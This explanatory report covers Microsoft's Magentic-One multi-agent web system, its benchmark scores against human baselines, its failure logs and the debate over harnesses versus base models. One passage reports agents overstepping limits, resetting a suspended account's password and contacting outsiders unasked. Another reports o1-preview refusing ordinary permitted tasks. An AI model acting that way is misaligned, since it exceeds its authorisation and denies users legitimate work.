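# Where generalist multi-agent web systems fall short of people, and why

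## What generalist web agents are and how they are tested

A generalist web agent is a computer program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out all kinds of tasks on the web and in a user's files. It might be asked to find a clinical trial's enrolment figure, add up a column in a spreadsheet, or remove a scammer's reviews from an online shop. The program lets the model act, look at the result and act again.

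Magentic-One, which Microsoft researchers released in November 2024, is an early and well-documented example of a generalist web agent. It correctly answered 38% of the questions on GAIA, a test for general assistants on which people had scored 92%. By June 2026, the top entry on GAIA's leaderboard had scored 93%. Whether agents have caught up with people depends on what an agent consists of and what the 92% and 93% scores measure.

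### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model takes in text, produces text and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can write a request to search the web but cannot run the search. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes how a program gets around these limits by running the model in a loop. The program gives the model the user's request and the current state of the page or file. The model writes an action. The program performs it and gives the model the result, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit. One turn of this loop is a step.

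*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a web benchmark and some basic agents tested on it. At each step, the model received the objective, the page's address, the open tabs, its previous action and a text outline of the page in which every link and button had a number. If the "Add to Cart" button was number 1582, the model could write a command to click 1582, and the browser would click it. Other commands let the model type, scroll, switch tabs, go to an address or end the run with an answer. The program stopped a run after 30 steps, or sooner if the model kept repeating itself or produced three invalid commands in a row.

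The harness is everything around the model (the instructions, the tools, the memory, the loop and its limits). Some writers call it the scaffold, while others use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tools. The model itself is called the base model.

Small changes to the harness can affect scores considerably. Zhou and colleagues had told the model to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. When the researchers deleted the instruction, its overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, although it became worse at spotting impossible tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports a larger gain. The company's model Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, after researchers repaired the grading and gave the model a less restrictive harness.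 The 95% score reflects both changes, so the harness's effect can't be isolated from these two scores.

A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its harness together. United Nations University researchers make the same point about agents in everyday use. To isolate the models' effect, a tester has to keep the harness constant. In one comparison, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 12 models through the same browser harness on the same 33 tasks.

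Many agents have a single job, such as fixing software bugs, and their designers can shape the tools and instructions around it. The designer of a generalist does not know what the user will ask for. For this reason, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, ran one configuration of their multi-agent system on three quite different benchmarks. Apart from base models used on their own, no earlier system in their comparison had done this. In their system, a lead agent directs others that browse, read files and write code. They did give the system separate instructions about answer format for each benchmark, and on WebArena the agents also needed login details and a note explaining that the forum called Reddit was a lookalike.

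### The three benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two conditions for a trustworthy benchmark. An agent can succeed at a task only if it has the skill being tested, and the check passes if and only if the agent has succeeded. Magentic-One's three benchmarks try to meet these conditions in different ways.

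*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple for a person to understand but tedious to answer. Each has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list, and a program checks that the agent's reply matches it almost exactly. The answers do not appear in plain text on the web. When the researchers typed the questions into a search engine, the first page of results revealed the answers to about 7% of the easiest questions and none of the others.

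The questions are divided into three levels by how many steps and tools their writers needed to answer them. Level 1 questions take roughly five steps at most and no more than one tool, Level 2 questions take five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 has no limit on either. These limits are approximate, and one Level 1 question took its writer eight steps. Some questions come with an image, a spreadsheet or a sound file. All are in English, and none requires the agent to post, book or upload anything. The researchers keep 300 of the answers secret and ask the public not to repost the remaining questions, because a model trained on the answers would reproduce them instead of finding them.

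The tasks in *AssistantBench* are closer to ordinary errands. Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) started with searches that 18 participants had recently done for themselves, paid crowdworkers to write variations, and added tasks from professionals in fields such as biology and law. The 214 tasks each take a person at least several minutes, and the answers are spread across 525 pages on 258 websites. One task is to find which supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago sell a ready-to-eat salad for under $15.

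The agent works on the live web, which makes the test realistic but means its tasks and answers can go out of date. Yoran and colleagues expected that 41.1% of the answers might change in the long run. Two years later, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reported an audit of runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 21.7% of the AssistantBench cases, the task no longer worked, for instance because a search engine had closed or a site had added a CAPTCHA.

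Zhou and colleagues avoided that problem by building WebArena, which consists of working copies of a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's back office, along with a map, an offline Wikipedia and a few smaller aids. Testers run the sites on their own machines and can reset them after each attempt. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and many require the agent to change something on a site.

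Scripts check the results. If a task was to ask a question in the New York forum, the script finds the newest post and checks its location and content. For tasks that end in a written answer, the script checks for an exact match or required phrases, or has GPT-4 judge whether the answer means the same as the answer key.

Such scripts can be too strict. Five of 23 WebArena failures in the 2026 audit were acceptable work that the checker had rejected. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes a review of 229 WebArena tasks that found 75 annotation errors and 59 grading problems, so even a faultless agent would score below 100%.

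### One question, step by step

Fourney and colleagues quote a GAIA question that shows how much a short request can contain. The agent has to find the two U.S. cities where presidents were born that are farthest apart, counting from the westernmost to the easternmost, and give only their names, in alphabetical order and separated by a comma.

Before browsing, the agent has to work out from the question's wording that the answer is the westernmost and easternmost cities, so it need not measure the distance between every pair. It then has to plan the steps of finding the birthplaces, getting their coordinates and comparing them.

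To find the birthplaces, the agent must navigate the web, which means choosing a search phrase, picking a reliable page and scrolling through all of it. It must then read carefully to extract the list. If it misses a town in the middle of the country, its answer can still be right, but if it misses the town at either extreme, the answer will be wrong and nothing will signal the error. The agent must also retain the list for later steps, which depends on its memory and therefore partly on the harness.

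Next the agent looks up a few dozen coordinates and sorts them, which is best done by writing and running a little code. Finally it must recognise that it has finished and follow the formatting instructions. Alphabetical order may reverse the west-to-east order in which the agent found the cities, and a reply that adds the states would probably not match the expected answer.

Fourney and colleagues say GAIA tasks require web navigation, coding and reasoning. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark grades only the final answer, not how an agent reached it. A lucky guess therefore earns full marks, while an agent whose answer is wrong only by a comma scores no better than one that never started the task.

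### Where the human scores come from

The 92% human score on GAIA comes from the benchmark's quality checks. After the question writers drafted 623 questions, two other annotators independently answered each one to check that it had a single answer. Mialon and colleagues kept a question if both annotators agreed with the writer, or if one agreed and the other had clearly made a mistake. They calculated the human score as the annotators' share of correct answers on the questions they kept. People scored 94% on Level 1, 92% on Level 2 and 87% on Level 3, and took an average of about 7, 11 and 18 minutes per question.

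This procedure somewhat inflates the human score. A question that both annotators got wrong could not count as valid, so at least one of them was right on every question counted, and the human score could not fall below 50%. The filter was reasonable because a question on which nobody agrees is probably a bad one, but it would also have removed good questions that are hard.

The annotators were also unrepresentative of people in general, since they were paid workers living in the United States and nearly all had a university degree. The 92% is a reasonable estimate of how often an educated, English-speaking person who is paid to concentrate will get a fair question right. Mialon and colleagues write of matching the "average human", but the sample is too narrow to support that description.

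To get WebArena's human score, Zhou and colleagues gave one task from each of 170 templates to five computer science graduate students, who completed 78.24% of them in an average of 110 seconds per task. Half of the failures were slips, such as reporting a distance instead of a travel time or giving a name without the e-mail address, and in the rest the students strayed further from the task.

Such a figure is not an upper limit on human ability, because a student who spent another minute checking would presumably have done better. It also does not describe the ordinary web user, because some of the tasks depend on knowing what a merge request is (a proposal to add changes to a software project), and Zhou and colleagues point out that an average person may not know this.

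The sample is also small. The published percentages fit 133 successes in 170 attempts, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way. Fourney and colleagues report a margin of 2.8 points, which would require 812 attempts. An agent that scores 75% or 80% on WebArena is therefore not clearly worse or better than the students.

AssistantBench has no human score to compare with the others. Yoran and colleagues knew that people could do the tasks, since many came from errands the participants had already run, but did not publish a success rate for people working under test conditions. Agents' low scores therefore show that they fail at things people do, but not how far they trail people.

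Thin documentation of this sort is common. In *Position* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue that human baselines in AI testing need far more rigour and openness before they can be used to compare people with machines. The earlier workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), reviewed 113 such baselines and found shortcomings in their methods. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit.

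### Whole tasks and partial credit

Suppose an employer asks two agents to post five job advertisements each, and a script checks each advertisement's title, salary, closing date and category. The first agent posts all five, with only the closing date wrong in each. The second posts two correct advertisements and then crashes.

Under strict completion, a task counts only if every check passes, so the first agent scores 0% and the second 40%. Partial scoring averages the share of checks passed, which gives the first agent 75% and the second 40%. The ranking reverses even though both agents did the same work as before. A strict score for an agent should therefore never be compared with a partial score for a person or another agent.

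GAIA and WebArena use strict scoring. AssistantBench reports an exact-match figure too, but its main measure, which Yoran and colleagues call accuracy, rewards closeness. For a written answer it depends on the overlap in words. For a number, with a correct answer *A* and a reply *A′*, the score is

max{0, 1 − log₁₀(max(*A*, *A′*) / min(*A*, *A′*))}

If the correct price is $100, a reply of $50 scores about 0.70 and a reply of $1,000 scores 0. The best GPT-4 system in the original study scored 25.2% by accuracy but only 9.9% by exact match.

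There is a good argument for partial credit, because developers want to see how close a failed agent came to being useful. In Anthropic's example, a customer-service agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is closer to being useful than one that fails at once. Mialon and colleagues defend the strict rule, arguing that even a small remaining error rate means a person must still check and finish the task, so it is only partly automated.

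Partial credit also rewards an agent for always giving an answer. On AssistantBench, a GPT-4 model without web access scored 22.2% by accuracy, twice as much as the researchers' own web agent, mainly because it answered nine in ten questions while the web agent answered about a third. Some newer studies report both pass-or-fail results and partial progress. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers kept the original pass-or-fail score, corrected cases the checker had wrongly marked as failures, and separately estimated how far the agent had progressed after each action.

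A gap between an agent and a person can thus have several causes. The harness may lack a tool or be badly designed, the base model may be too weak, the task may be so long that small errors accumulate, or the test may measure the wrong thing. The rest of this report covers where agents still trail people in late 2026 and which of these explanations the evidence favours.

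## How Magentic-One works, and where it failed in 2024

Magentic-One has five components. The Orchestrator plans the work and assigns tasks to the others. WebSurfer operates a web browser, FileSurfer opens documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. Fourney and colleagues call all five "agents", although ComputerTerminal contains no language model.

In the standard version, the other four run on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can process images and text. The researchers also tested a version in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model built for logical reasoning, wrote the Orchestrator's plans and the Coder's programs. Because o1-preview could read only text, GPT-4o still handled the browser and the files.

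Dividing the work gives each agent fewer options to choose from. A single agent with every tool must pick from dozens of actions at each step, while the Orchestrator picks one of four workers, which then picks from its own short list. The researchers divided the team by tool rather than by job title because job titles overlap: a "researcher" and a "data analyst" might both need a browser and a way to run code.

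### The two loops

The Orchestrator works in two nested loops. In the outer loop it makes the plan, and in the inner loop it carries out the plan one instruction at a time.

When a request arrives, the Orchestrator starts a task ledger, where it lists known facts, facts to look up, facts to derive by calculation or reasoning, and educated guesses. It includes guesses because a language model often recalls an answer only partly from its training data. Labelling such an answer as a guess lets the team fall back on it when stuck or out of time, without treating it as established.

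The Orchestrator then reads a short description of each worker and adds a plan to the ledger. The plan is a series of steps in ordinary English, each assigned to a worker. Fourney and colleagues regard it as a hint that no agent has to follow exactly, and they compare it to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Now the inner loop begins. At each turn the Orchestrator answers five questions, and its answers form a second set of notes, the progress ledger:

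1. Has the team fully satisfied the request?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is the team making progress?
4. Which worker should act next?
5. What instruction or question should that worker receive?

If the request is complete, the loop ends. Otherwise the chosen worker acts and reports back, and the Orchestrator answers the five questions again.

The Orchestrator also counts stalls, adding one whenever it judges that the team is repeating itself or making no progress. In the 2024 experiments, the team carried on until the count passed two, which gave it some room to recover from a small mistake. The Orchestrator then left the inner loop and wrote down what had probably gone wrong, what it had learned and what to try next. It then updated the task ledger and revised the plan.

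After every change of plan, all the agents clear their working memory and start over. This removes the clutter of the failed attempt, but it also makes the next attempt depend heavily on what the Orchestrator wrote in the ledger.

The process stops when the Orchestrator judges the task complete or the team reaches a limit on time or attempts. The Orchestrator then reviews the transcript and the ledger and gives a final answer or its best guess. A guess can raise the GAIA score but cannot lower it.

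### What each worker can do

WebSurfer is the most complex worker. Fourney and colleagues compare its exchanges with the Orchestrator to a phone call with technical support, in which the Orchestrator decides what to do but cannot touch the page. The Orchestrator sends a request in plain language, and WebSurfer turns it into a single action. WebSurfer then returns a screenshot and a written description of the result.

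Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.agents.web_surfer._multimodal_web_surfer*, the program file for WebSurfer from around the time of the release, shows which actions the agent can take. WebSurfer can go to an address, search the web, go back, click, type into a field, scroll up or down by a page, or wait a few seconds. It can also summarise a whole page or answer a question about it, so the Orchestrator need not order one scroll after another. The file contains code for scrolling a panel inside a page, but that action is not available to the model.

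To click on something, WebSurfer has to match an intention such as "press Save" to a spot on the screen, a problem known as grounding. The program draws a numbered box around every link, button and field in the screenshot, and the model replies with a number. The model also receives a text list of the elements that scrolling up or down would reveal. The program removes old screenshots from the conversation, leaving the model with the current one and written descriptions of the earlier ones.

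FileSurfer works much the same way, but with a file viewer instead of a browser. It can list folders, move between them and open PDFs, Office documents, images, audio and video. The viewer is read-only and converts everything to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists.

Coder is GPT-4o without tools, instructed to write programs, analyse the other workers' findings and correct code that has failed. ComputerTerminal runs Python programs and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and can install programming libraries when a task needs them.

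### A task from start to finish

Fourney and colleagues illustrate the system with a GAIA question that comes with an image of a Python script. The agents have to run the script on a list of strings to get a web address, find a C++ program at that address, compile and run it, and report the sum of the third and fifth integers.

In the outer loop, the Orchestrator would record the image and the strings as given facts, the C++ program as something to look up, and the address and the final sum as things to derive. It would then write a plan assigning the steps to the workers.

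In the inner loop, the Orchestrator asks FileSurfer to extract the script from the image. Coder analyses the script, and ComputerTerminal runs it and returns the address. WebSurfer opens the page and copies out the C++ program. Coder analyses that program, and ComputerTerminal runs it. The Orchestrator then decides that the task is complete and reports the sum.

Suppose instead that FileSurfer misreads one character of the script, so the address doesn't work and WebSurfer reports an error. The Orchestrator might ask WebSurfer to try again, then to search for the address, then to try a slightly different one. After three turns without progress, the stall count passes two, and the Orchestrator must work out what went wrong. The new plan will start by rereading the image if the Orchestrator attributes the error to that step. If it attributes the error to the website, the second attempt will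 probably fail the same way, because the loops give the Orchestrator no information about where the mistake occurred.

### The scores

The researchers ran their tests between August and October 2024. Each task started in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, so that libraries installed or files deleted during one run could not affect later runs. The table gives percentages with 95% margins of error. The competing systems are the highest-scoring entries on the public leaderboards on 21 October 2024.

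| Benchmark | Magentic-One with GPT-4o | Magentic-One with GPT-4o and o1-preview | Best rival | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 32.3 ± 5.3 | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 40.5 ± 5.6 | 92 |
| WebArena | 32.8 ± 3.2 | not reported | 57.1 ± 3.4 | 78.2 |
| AssistantBench, accuracy (partial credit) | 25.3 ± 6.3 | 27.7 ± 6.5 | 26.4 ± 6.4 | no figure |
| AssistantBench, exact match | 11.0 ± 4.6 | 13.3 ± 4.9 | 13.8 ± 5.0 | no figure |

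Magentic-One did well compared with other systems of its day. Its scores on GAIA and AssistantBench were statistically indistinguishable from the best. On WebArena, two systems clearly beat it, WebPilot (37.2%) and Jace.AI (57.1%). Jace.AI's developers had not published their method or code, and WebArena's leaderboard relied on self-reported scores.

Magentic-One scored 54 points below people on GAIA and 45 points below them on WebArena, gaps far larger than any margin of error. Fourney and colleagues wrote in their announcement that the system was "still far from human-level performance".

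Other teams had built quite different harnesses around GPT-4o but got similar scores on GAIA. Three of them scored between 33% and 38%, compared with 32% for the version of Magentic-One that used only GPT-4o. The harness seems to have mattered more on WebArena, where BrowserGym, which also used GPT-4o, scored 23.5% and Magentic-One scored 32.8%.

The version with o1-preview has no WebArena score because the model refused so many tasks that Fourney and colleagues judged a fair comparison impossible. It refused 26% of the tasks on the code-hosting site and 12% of those in the shop's back office. One of the refused tasks was to create a group called "webagent" and add members to it. The refusals had nothing to do with the model's ability to browse or plan.

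The researchers also checked whether they had tuned the system to the test. WebArena has no hidden questions, so before they began, they split its tasks into 422 for finding and fixing problems and 390 that they ran only once, at the end. The system completed 35.1% of the first group and 30.5% of the second. They read this as a sign of at least mild overfitting, meaning that some of their fixes suited the particular tasks they had looked at. They may be right, but a gap of 4.6 points between groups of this size could also arise by chance.

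### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The next table breaks the scores down by difficulty or website. On each benchmark, the researchers compared Magentic-One with the best rival that had published figures at this level of detail: omne on GAIA, a system using Anthropic's Claude on AssistantBench, and WebPilot on WebArena. The WebArena comparison is approximate because WebPilot's developers counted each multi-site task under a single site.

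| Category | Magentic-One with GPT-4o | Magentic-One with GPT-4o and o1-preview | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | 46.2 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| GAIA Level 2 | 28.3 | 32.7 | 37.1 |
| GAIA Level 3 | 18.8 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| AssistantBench, easy | 69.9 | 73.4 | 81.0 |
| AssistantBench, medium | 35.6 | 47.1 | 44.6 |
| AssistantBench, hard | 16.9 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| WebArena, forum | 53.8 | – | 65.1 |
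| WebArena, shop | 33.2 | – | 36.9 |
| WebArena, shop's back office | 29.1 | – | 24.7 |
| WebArena, code hosting | 27.8 | – | 39.4 |
| WebArena, map | 34.9 | – | 33.9 |
| WebArena, several sites | 14.6 | – | – |

Magentic-One's score fell much more than people's as questions got harder. From Level 1 to Level 3 of GAIA, the human score fell by 7 points, while the stronger Magentic-One version's score fell by 32.

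Fourney and colleagues thought that Magentic-One competed better with its rivals on hard tasks than on easy ones. They guessed that planning, keeping ledgers and passing messages add a fixed amount of complexity to every task, which may be worthwhile in a long task but mostly creates more chances for error in a short one.

The figures only partly support this idea. The AssistantBench results fit it well, since Magentic-One lost to its rival on easy tasks and narrowly beat it on hard ones. The GAIA results for the version with o1-preview contradict it, since that version matched its rival on Level 1 but fell behind on the harder Levels 2 and 3. On WebArena, Magentic-One scored 11 points below WebPilot on the forum, where both systems had their highest scores, but it trailed by just as much on the code-hosting site, where it had its lowest score for any single site.

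Some of these percentages are also based on small counts. On Level 3 of GAIA, they are consistent with 11 correct answers for Magentic-One and 13 for its rival, out of about 48 questions each. Testing the overhead idea properly would require running the same base model on the same tasks with and without the team.

### Removing parts of the team

In an ablation study, the researchers removed one part of Magentic-One at a time and tested the system on GAIA's 165 public questions. They used the version that ran only on GPT-4o.

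Replacing the Orchestrator with a much simpler one that only chose which worker should act next cut performance by 31%. With the full Orchestrator in place, removing the parts that write and run code caused the smallest fall, 21%, and removing FileSurfer caused the largest, 39%. These figures are almost certainly relative to the full team's score, because a system that got only about a third of GAIA's hidden questions right could not have lost 39 percentage points.

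Fourney and colleagues took the 31% fall as evidence that the ledgers matter, but the simpler orchestrator also lacked a plan, progress checks, loop detection and a way to give a worker explicit instructions. The experiment shows that these features were useful together, but any one of them might account for most of the effect.

The results for the workers are easier to interpret. A team without FileSurfer did worst on questions that involve files, and a team without WebSurfer did worst on questions that involve browsing. FileSurfer mattered most on Level 2, where many questions come with attachments, and WebSurfer mattered most on Level 1.

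The remaining agents limited the losses by finding other ways to do the missing agents' work. When no agent could run code, FileSurfer read a program and worked out what it would print. When FileSurfer was missing, the others looked for a website that could display a PDF.

None of this shows that a team beats a single agent. Taking the browser away from a team removes a tool as well as an agent, and a single agent would presumably also do worse without a browser. The researchers left that comparison to future work.

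### What went wrong in the logs

Reading thousands of pages of Magentic-One's logs by hand would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers had GPT-4o do most of it.

For each task, GPT-4o condensed the log into a report on the root cause of the failure and any contributing factors. It then gave each report a few short labels of its own. The labels varied widely, so GPT-4o repeatedly merged similar ones in batches until the list stopped changing or a set number of rounds had passed. The researchers built the list from 200 randomly chosen logs, then applied it to all the logs from the development tasks across the three benchmarks.

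The most common label was for repeating actions that had already failed. For example, WebSurfer might run the same unsuccessful search several times, or the Orchestrator might keep assigning workers to an approach that was not working.

The next problem was that the Orchestrator would declare a task complete when no agent had verified the answer or confirmed that it met every condition in the request.

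The third was poor navigation. An agent would misread the layout of a site, click through one tab after another looking for a settings page, or return to the main menu by mistake. This was especially common on WebArena, where most of the work is navigating a site. Other labels covered failure to use available tools, ignored error messages, faulty code and poor communication between agents.

The design was supposed to prevent the two most common problems. The stall counter is meant to catch repetition, and the first of the five questions is whether the task is complete. But both safeguards rely on the judgement of the Orchestrator, which runs on the same kind of model as the workers it supervises. The counter does not increase if the Orchestrator wrongly judges that a search is making progress.

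During development, a wrong setting prevented the agents from logging in to one of the WebArena sites. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset its password. In a handful of other cases, agents tried to get help from people by posting on social media, emailing textbook writers or drafting a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because the researchers stopped them.

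The labels are a rough guide at best. GPT-4o both attempted the tasks and diagnosed the failures, and Fourney and colleagues do not report checking its labels against human ones. Some of the examples attached to the labels, such as a data migration and a set of revisions to manuscript drafts, do not look like tasks from any of the three benchmarks, so GPT-4o may have invented details. The labels also describe symptoms without identifying their causes. An agent may repeat a failed click because the model reasons badly or because its list of actions lacks the one it needs. Later researchers have used human annotators to study Magentic-One's failure logs.

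### The limits of the design

Some of the failures followed directly from how the researchers had built the workers, and they list these limits themselves.

Coder writes a complete new Python program in response to every request, so it has to rewrite the whole program to fix a bug. That is tolerable for a thirty-line script, but it makes Coder unsuitable for existing software with many files, where the job is usually to change a few lines. According to the Magentic-One paper, the system could not compete on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, until this changed.

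Starting afresh each time also causes a subtler mistake, because Coder sometimes calls a function that it defined only in an earlier program. The researchers suggested a notebook format, in which each new piece of code adds to the previous ones. AutoGen, the Microsoft software on which they had built the system, already supported this.

WebSurfer cannot watch videos because it receives only still screenshots. It can only look for a transcript or captions, which don't help if the question is about something that appears on screen but that nobody mentions. It also cannot hover over or drag items, because neither is on its list of available actions. Some menus open only when the pointer rests on them, and many online maps have to be dragged. On such pages, the Orchestrator may have a good plan that WebSurfer cannot carry out.

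FileSurfer loses information when it converts documents to text. A table of figures may survive, but a chart, the position of a caption or the colour of a heading may not, so the agents cannot answer questions about a document's layout or illustrations. Sound files go through a speech transcriber, which keeps the words but discards music and all other sounds. GAIA includes questions about layout, illustrations and non-speech sounds, so some of the gap between Magentic-One and people came from information the agents never received.

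The team also learns nothing from one task to the next. Within a task, the Orchestrator can record that a certain menu leads nowhere, but the system discards the note when the task ends. This was particularly wasteful on WebArena, where many tasks need the same small routines, such as finding a user's profile. The agents had to rediscover these routines each time, which the researchers describe as "exhausting and frustrating to watch". It is not clear how many points memory across tasks would have added. AWM, a rival built around a memory of past workflows, scored 35.5% with GPT-4, statistically no better than Magentic-One's 32.8%.

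The team's membership is also fixed, so a task may need a specialist that the team lacks. Even when a task needs only a browser, the other workers stay on the Orchestrator's list and may interfere with its decisions. Tyler Payne, a research engineer at Microsoft, gives the example of a task involving Git, a system for tracking versions of code. The Orchestrator could send the task to ComputerTerminal or WebSurfer, and has to choose the better one. The developers can correct repeated bad choices by giving the Orchestrator examples, but this becomes harder once users add their own tools. Payne's group found that adding even a sensible tool can lower an agent's performance.

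Finally, Magentic-One was slow and expensive. Most tasks required dozens of calls to a language model, and each task perhaps took tens of minutes and cost several dollars. Fourney and colleagues estimated these figures roughly rather than measuring them formally. People had answered even GAIA's hardest questions in under 20 minutes on average. Benchmark scores did not account for time or money, so a correct answer received full credit even if a person could have found it sooner.

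### What Microsoft did next

Microsoft soon filled one of the gaps with VideoSurfer, an extra worker that can join a Magentic-One team. According to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.agents.video_surfer._video_surfer*, VideoSurfer transcribes the speech in a video file stored on the computer, uses the transcript to find the relevant moment and can then take screenshots from that point.

The company also gave users a larger role. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a system in which the user helps write the plan, can take over some of the work and approves certain actions before the agents carry them out. It has a long-term memory, which Magentic-One lacked. Its developers argued that human help could make agents useful even though they still fell short of people in most fields.

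Other work aimed to reduce the cost. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes a small model that operates a browser by itself. It takes in screenshots without numbered boxes and produces clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. It costs a few cents per task on average and is small enough to run on a user's own computer.

Microsoft combined the two approaches in 2026. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes a model called MagenticBrain, which plans, writes code and hands browser tasks to Fara1.5, the successor to Fara-7B. The two models divide the work much as Orchestrator and WebSurfer did, but Microsoft trained each for its role, whereas Magentic-One relied on a general-purpose model with special instructions. The new harness plans one step at a time and summarises earlier events, and Fara1.5 can store important information over hundreds of steps. The largest version of Fara1.5 scored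 more than 90% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on popular websites.

Microsoft needed many example runs to train Fara1.5. It had previously generated such runs with a team of agents. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports that a new program based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83% on Online-Mind2Web, 16 points more than the team. Because the new program also had a newer base model, the gain does not show whether the new design helped.

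Magentic-One was originally built on AutoGen, which is now a legacy product. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, AutoGen will receive bug fixes and security updates but no investment in new features. Its replacement, Microsoft Agent Framework, includes the Orchestrator's method, which developers can apply to their own workers. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that this "magentic" pattern was stable in both Python and .NET. Microsoft warns in its documentation that nobody has tested how well the pattern performs outside the original Magentic-One design.

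## Four explanations of why agents fall short

WebSurfer could not open menus that appear only when the pointer rests on them. One response is to add a hover action. Another is to wait for a better model, which might guess the address of the page behind the menu and go straight there. Someone who studies long tasks would point out that an agent can usually get past one awkward menu, but has fifty chances to get stuck in a task with fifty of them. An auditor would ask whether the menu worked at all, and whether the benchmark's script would have accepted the right result.

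These responses correspond to the four possible causes of the gap between agents and people: design, base models, task length and measurement. All four can apply to the same failure. The dispute is over which accounts for most of the gap, and therefore whether developers should work on harnesses, models, memory or better tests.

### Missing tools and poor design

In 2024, Fourney and colleagues called Magentic-One's multi-agent design "a principal contributing factor" to its performance. They observed that most of the other top systems on their benchmarks also used several agents, and they expected multi-agent designs to become the leading way of building agents.

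Their argument is partly about engineering. When each agent has one kind of job, developers can choose a model, instructions and tools to suit it. WebSurfer needs a model that can interpret images but not one that writes good code, and a small, cheap model might be enough to find the right button. Fourney and colleagues compare this to object-oriented programming, in which programmers build software from self-contained, reusable units. Developers can also fill a gap in the team's abilities by adding an agent, without rewriting the others. Microsoft later did this with VideoSurfer, an agent that can watch videos.

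Fourney and colleagues also expected missing actions, such as hovering and dragging, to become less of a problem over time. They thought the industry would standardise its tools, making many more available to agents, and that agents would get better at operating software made for people, which depends on base models as much as on tools.

Many of the top systems are teams of agents, but this is weak evidence that the design helps. If most developers were building teams in 2024, most of the top systems would have been teams whether or not dividing the work helped.

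Developers of coding agents have since made a broader case for the harness. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), an essay from April, treats the model as only one input to a working agent and the harness as the developer's responsibility. Whenever the agent makes a mistake, the developer should change the harness so that the agent cannot repeat it. This improves the agent even if its model stays the same.

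CustomGPT.ai, the company behind the 93% score on GAIA, credits its harness for the result. *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) describes how a handful of engineers spent five months and about $30,000 on the project without training their own model. Their harness assumes the model is wrong and checks its every action and output. It has a fallback for every outside service, including up to seven ways of fetching a web page if earlier attempts fail. It also gives the model a wide range of tools. These features address the unverified answers, repeated failures and unused tools seen in Magentic-One's logs.

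The company says the agent's ability came "not from a bigger model", but its harness ran on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were far stronger than the GPT-4o of 2024. The announcement gives no score for the same models in a plainer harness, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the harness. The company sells agents and is building the same methods into them.

Comparisons that hold the model constant are more informative. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) cites Harness-Bench, a test in which one model scored between 52.4 and 76.2 on the same 106 tasks, depending on its harness. McAteer, who builds agents, concludes that "half the agent is the harness". The 24-point range shows that the choice of harness matters, but not that the harness accounts for half of an agent's ability.

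*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, found a much smaller effect on success. Across two models and three coding harnesses, the choice of harness changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points. It affected cost far more, with one harness using up to 40 times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) as another for each task solved. A good harness may therefore be valuable partly because it saves money, which most benchmark scores do not reflect.

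### Weak base models

Conffab's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) compares the dispute to an old argument in finance. If a trader makes $3 million in profit, how much is due to skill, and how much would any competent person have made in the same seat at the same bank? For agents, the base model is the trader and the harness is the seat. The two camps are called Big Model and Big Harness.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, belongs to the Big Model camp. Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, quoted an interview in March 2026 in which he said that "all the secret sauce, it's all in the model" and called Claude Code the thinnest possible wrapper around it. The team had rewritten the program from scratch every three or four weeks, and it had become simpler. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown takes a similar position. According to BestHub's *Big Model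 vs Big Harness*, he thinks reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have made complex scaffolds unnecessary and will eventually replace them.

Supporters of this view often appeal to the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 argument about the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, speech or vision into their programs, but general methods that used more computation overtook them. *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* applies the lesson to agents. Manus restructured its harness five times in six months to remove rigid assumptions, and LangChain rebuilt its research agent three times in a year. After Vercel removed 80% of its agent's tools, the agent took fewer steps and responded faster. If a lack of tools were the main problem, removing most of the agent's tools should have made it worse.

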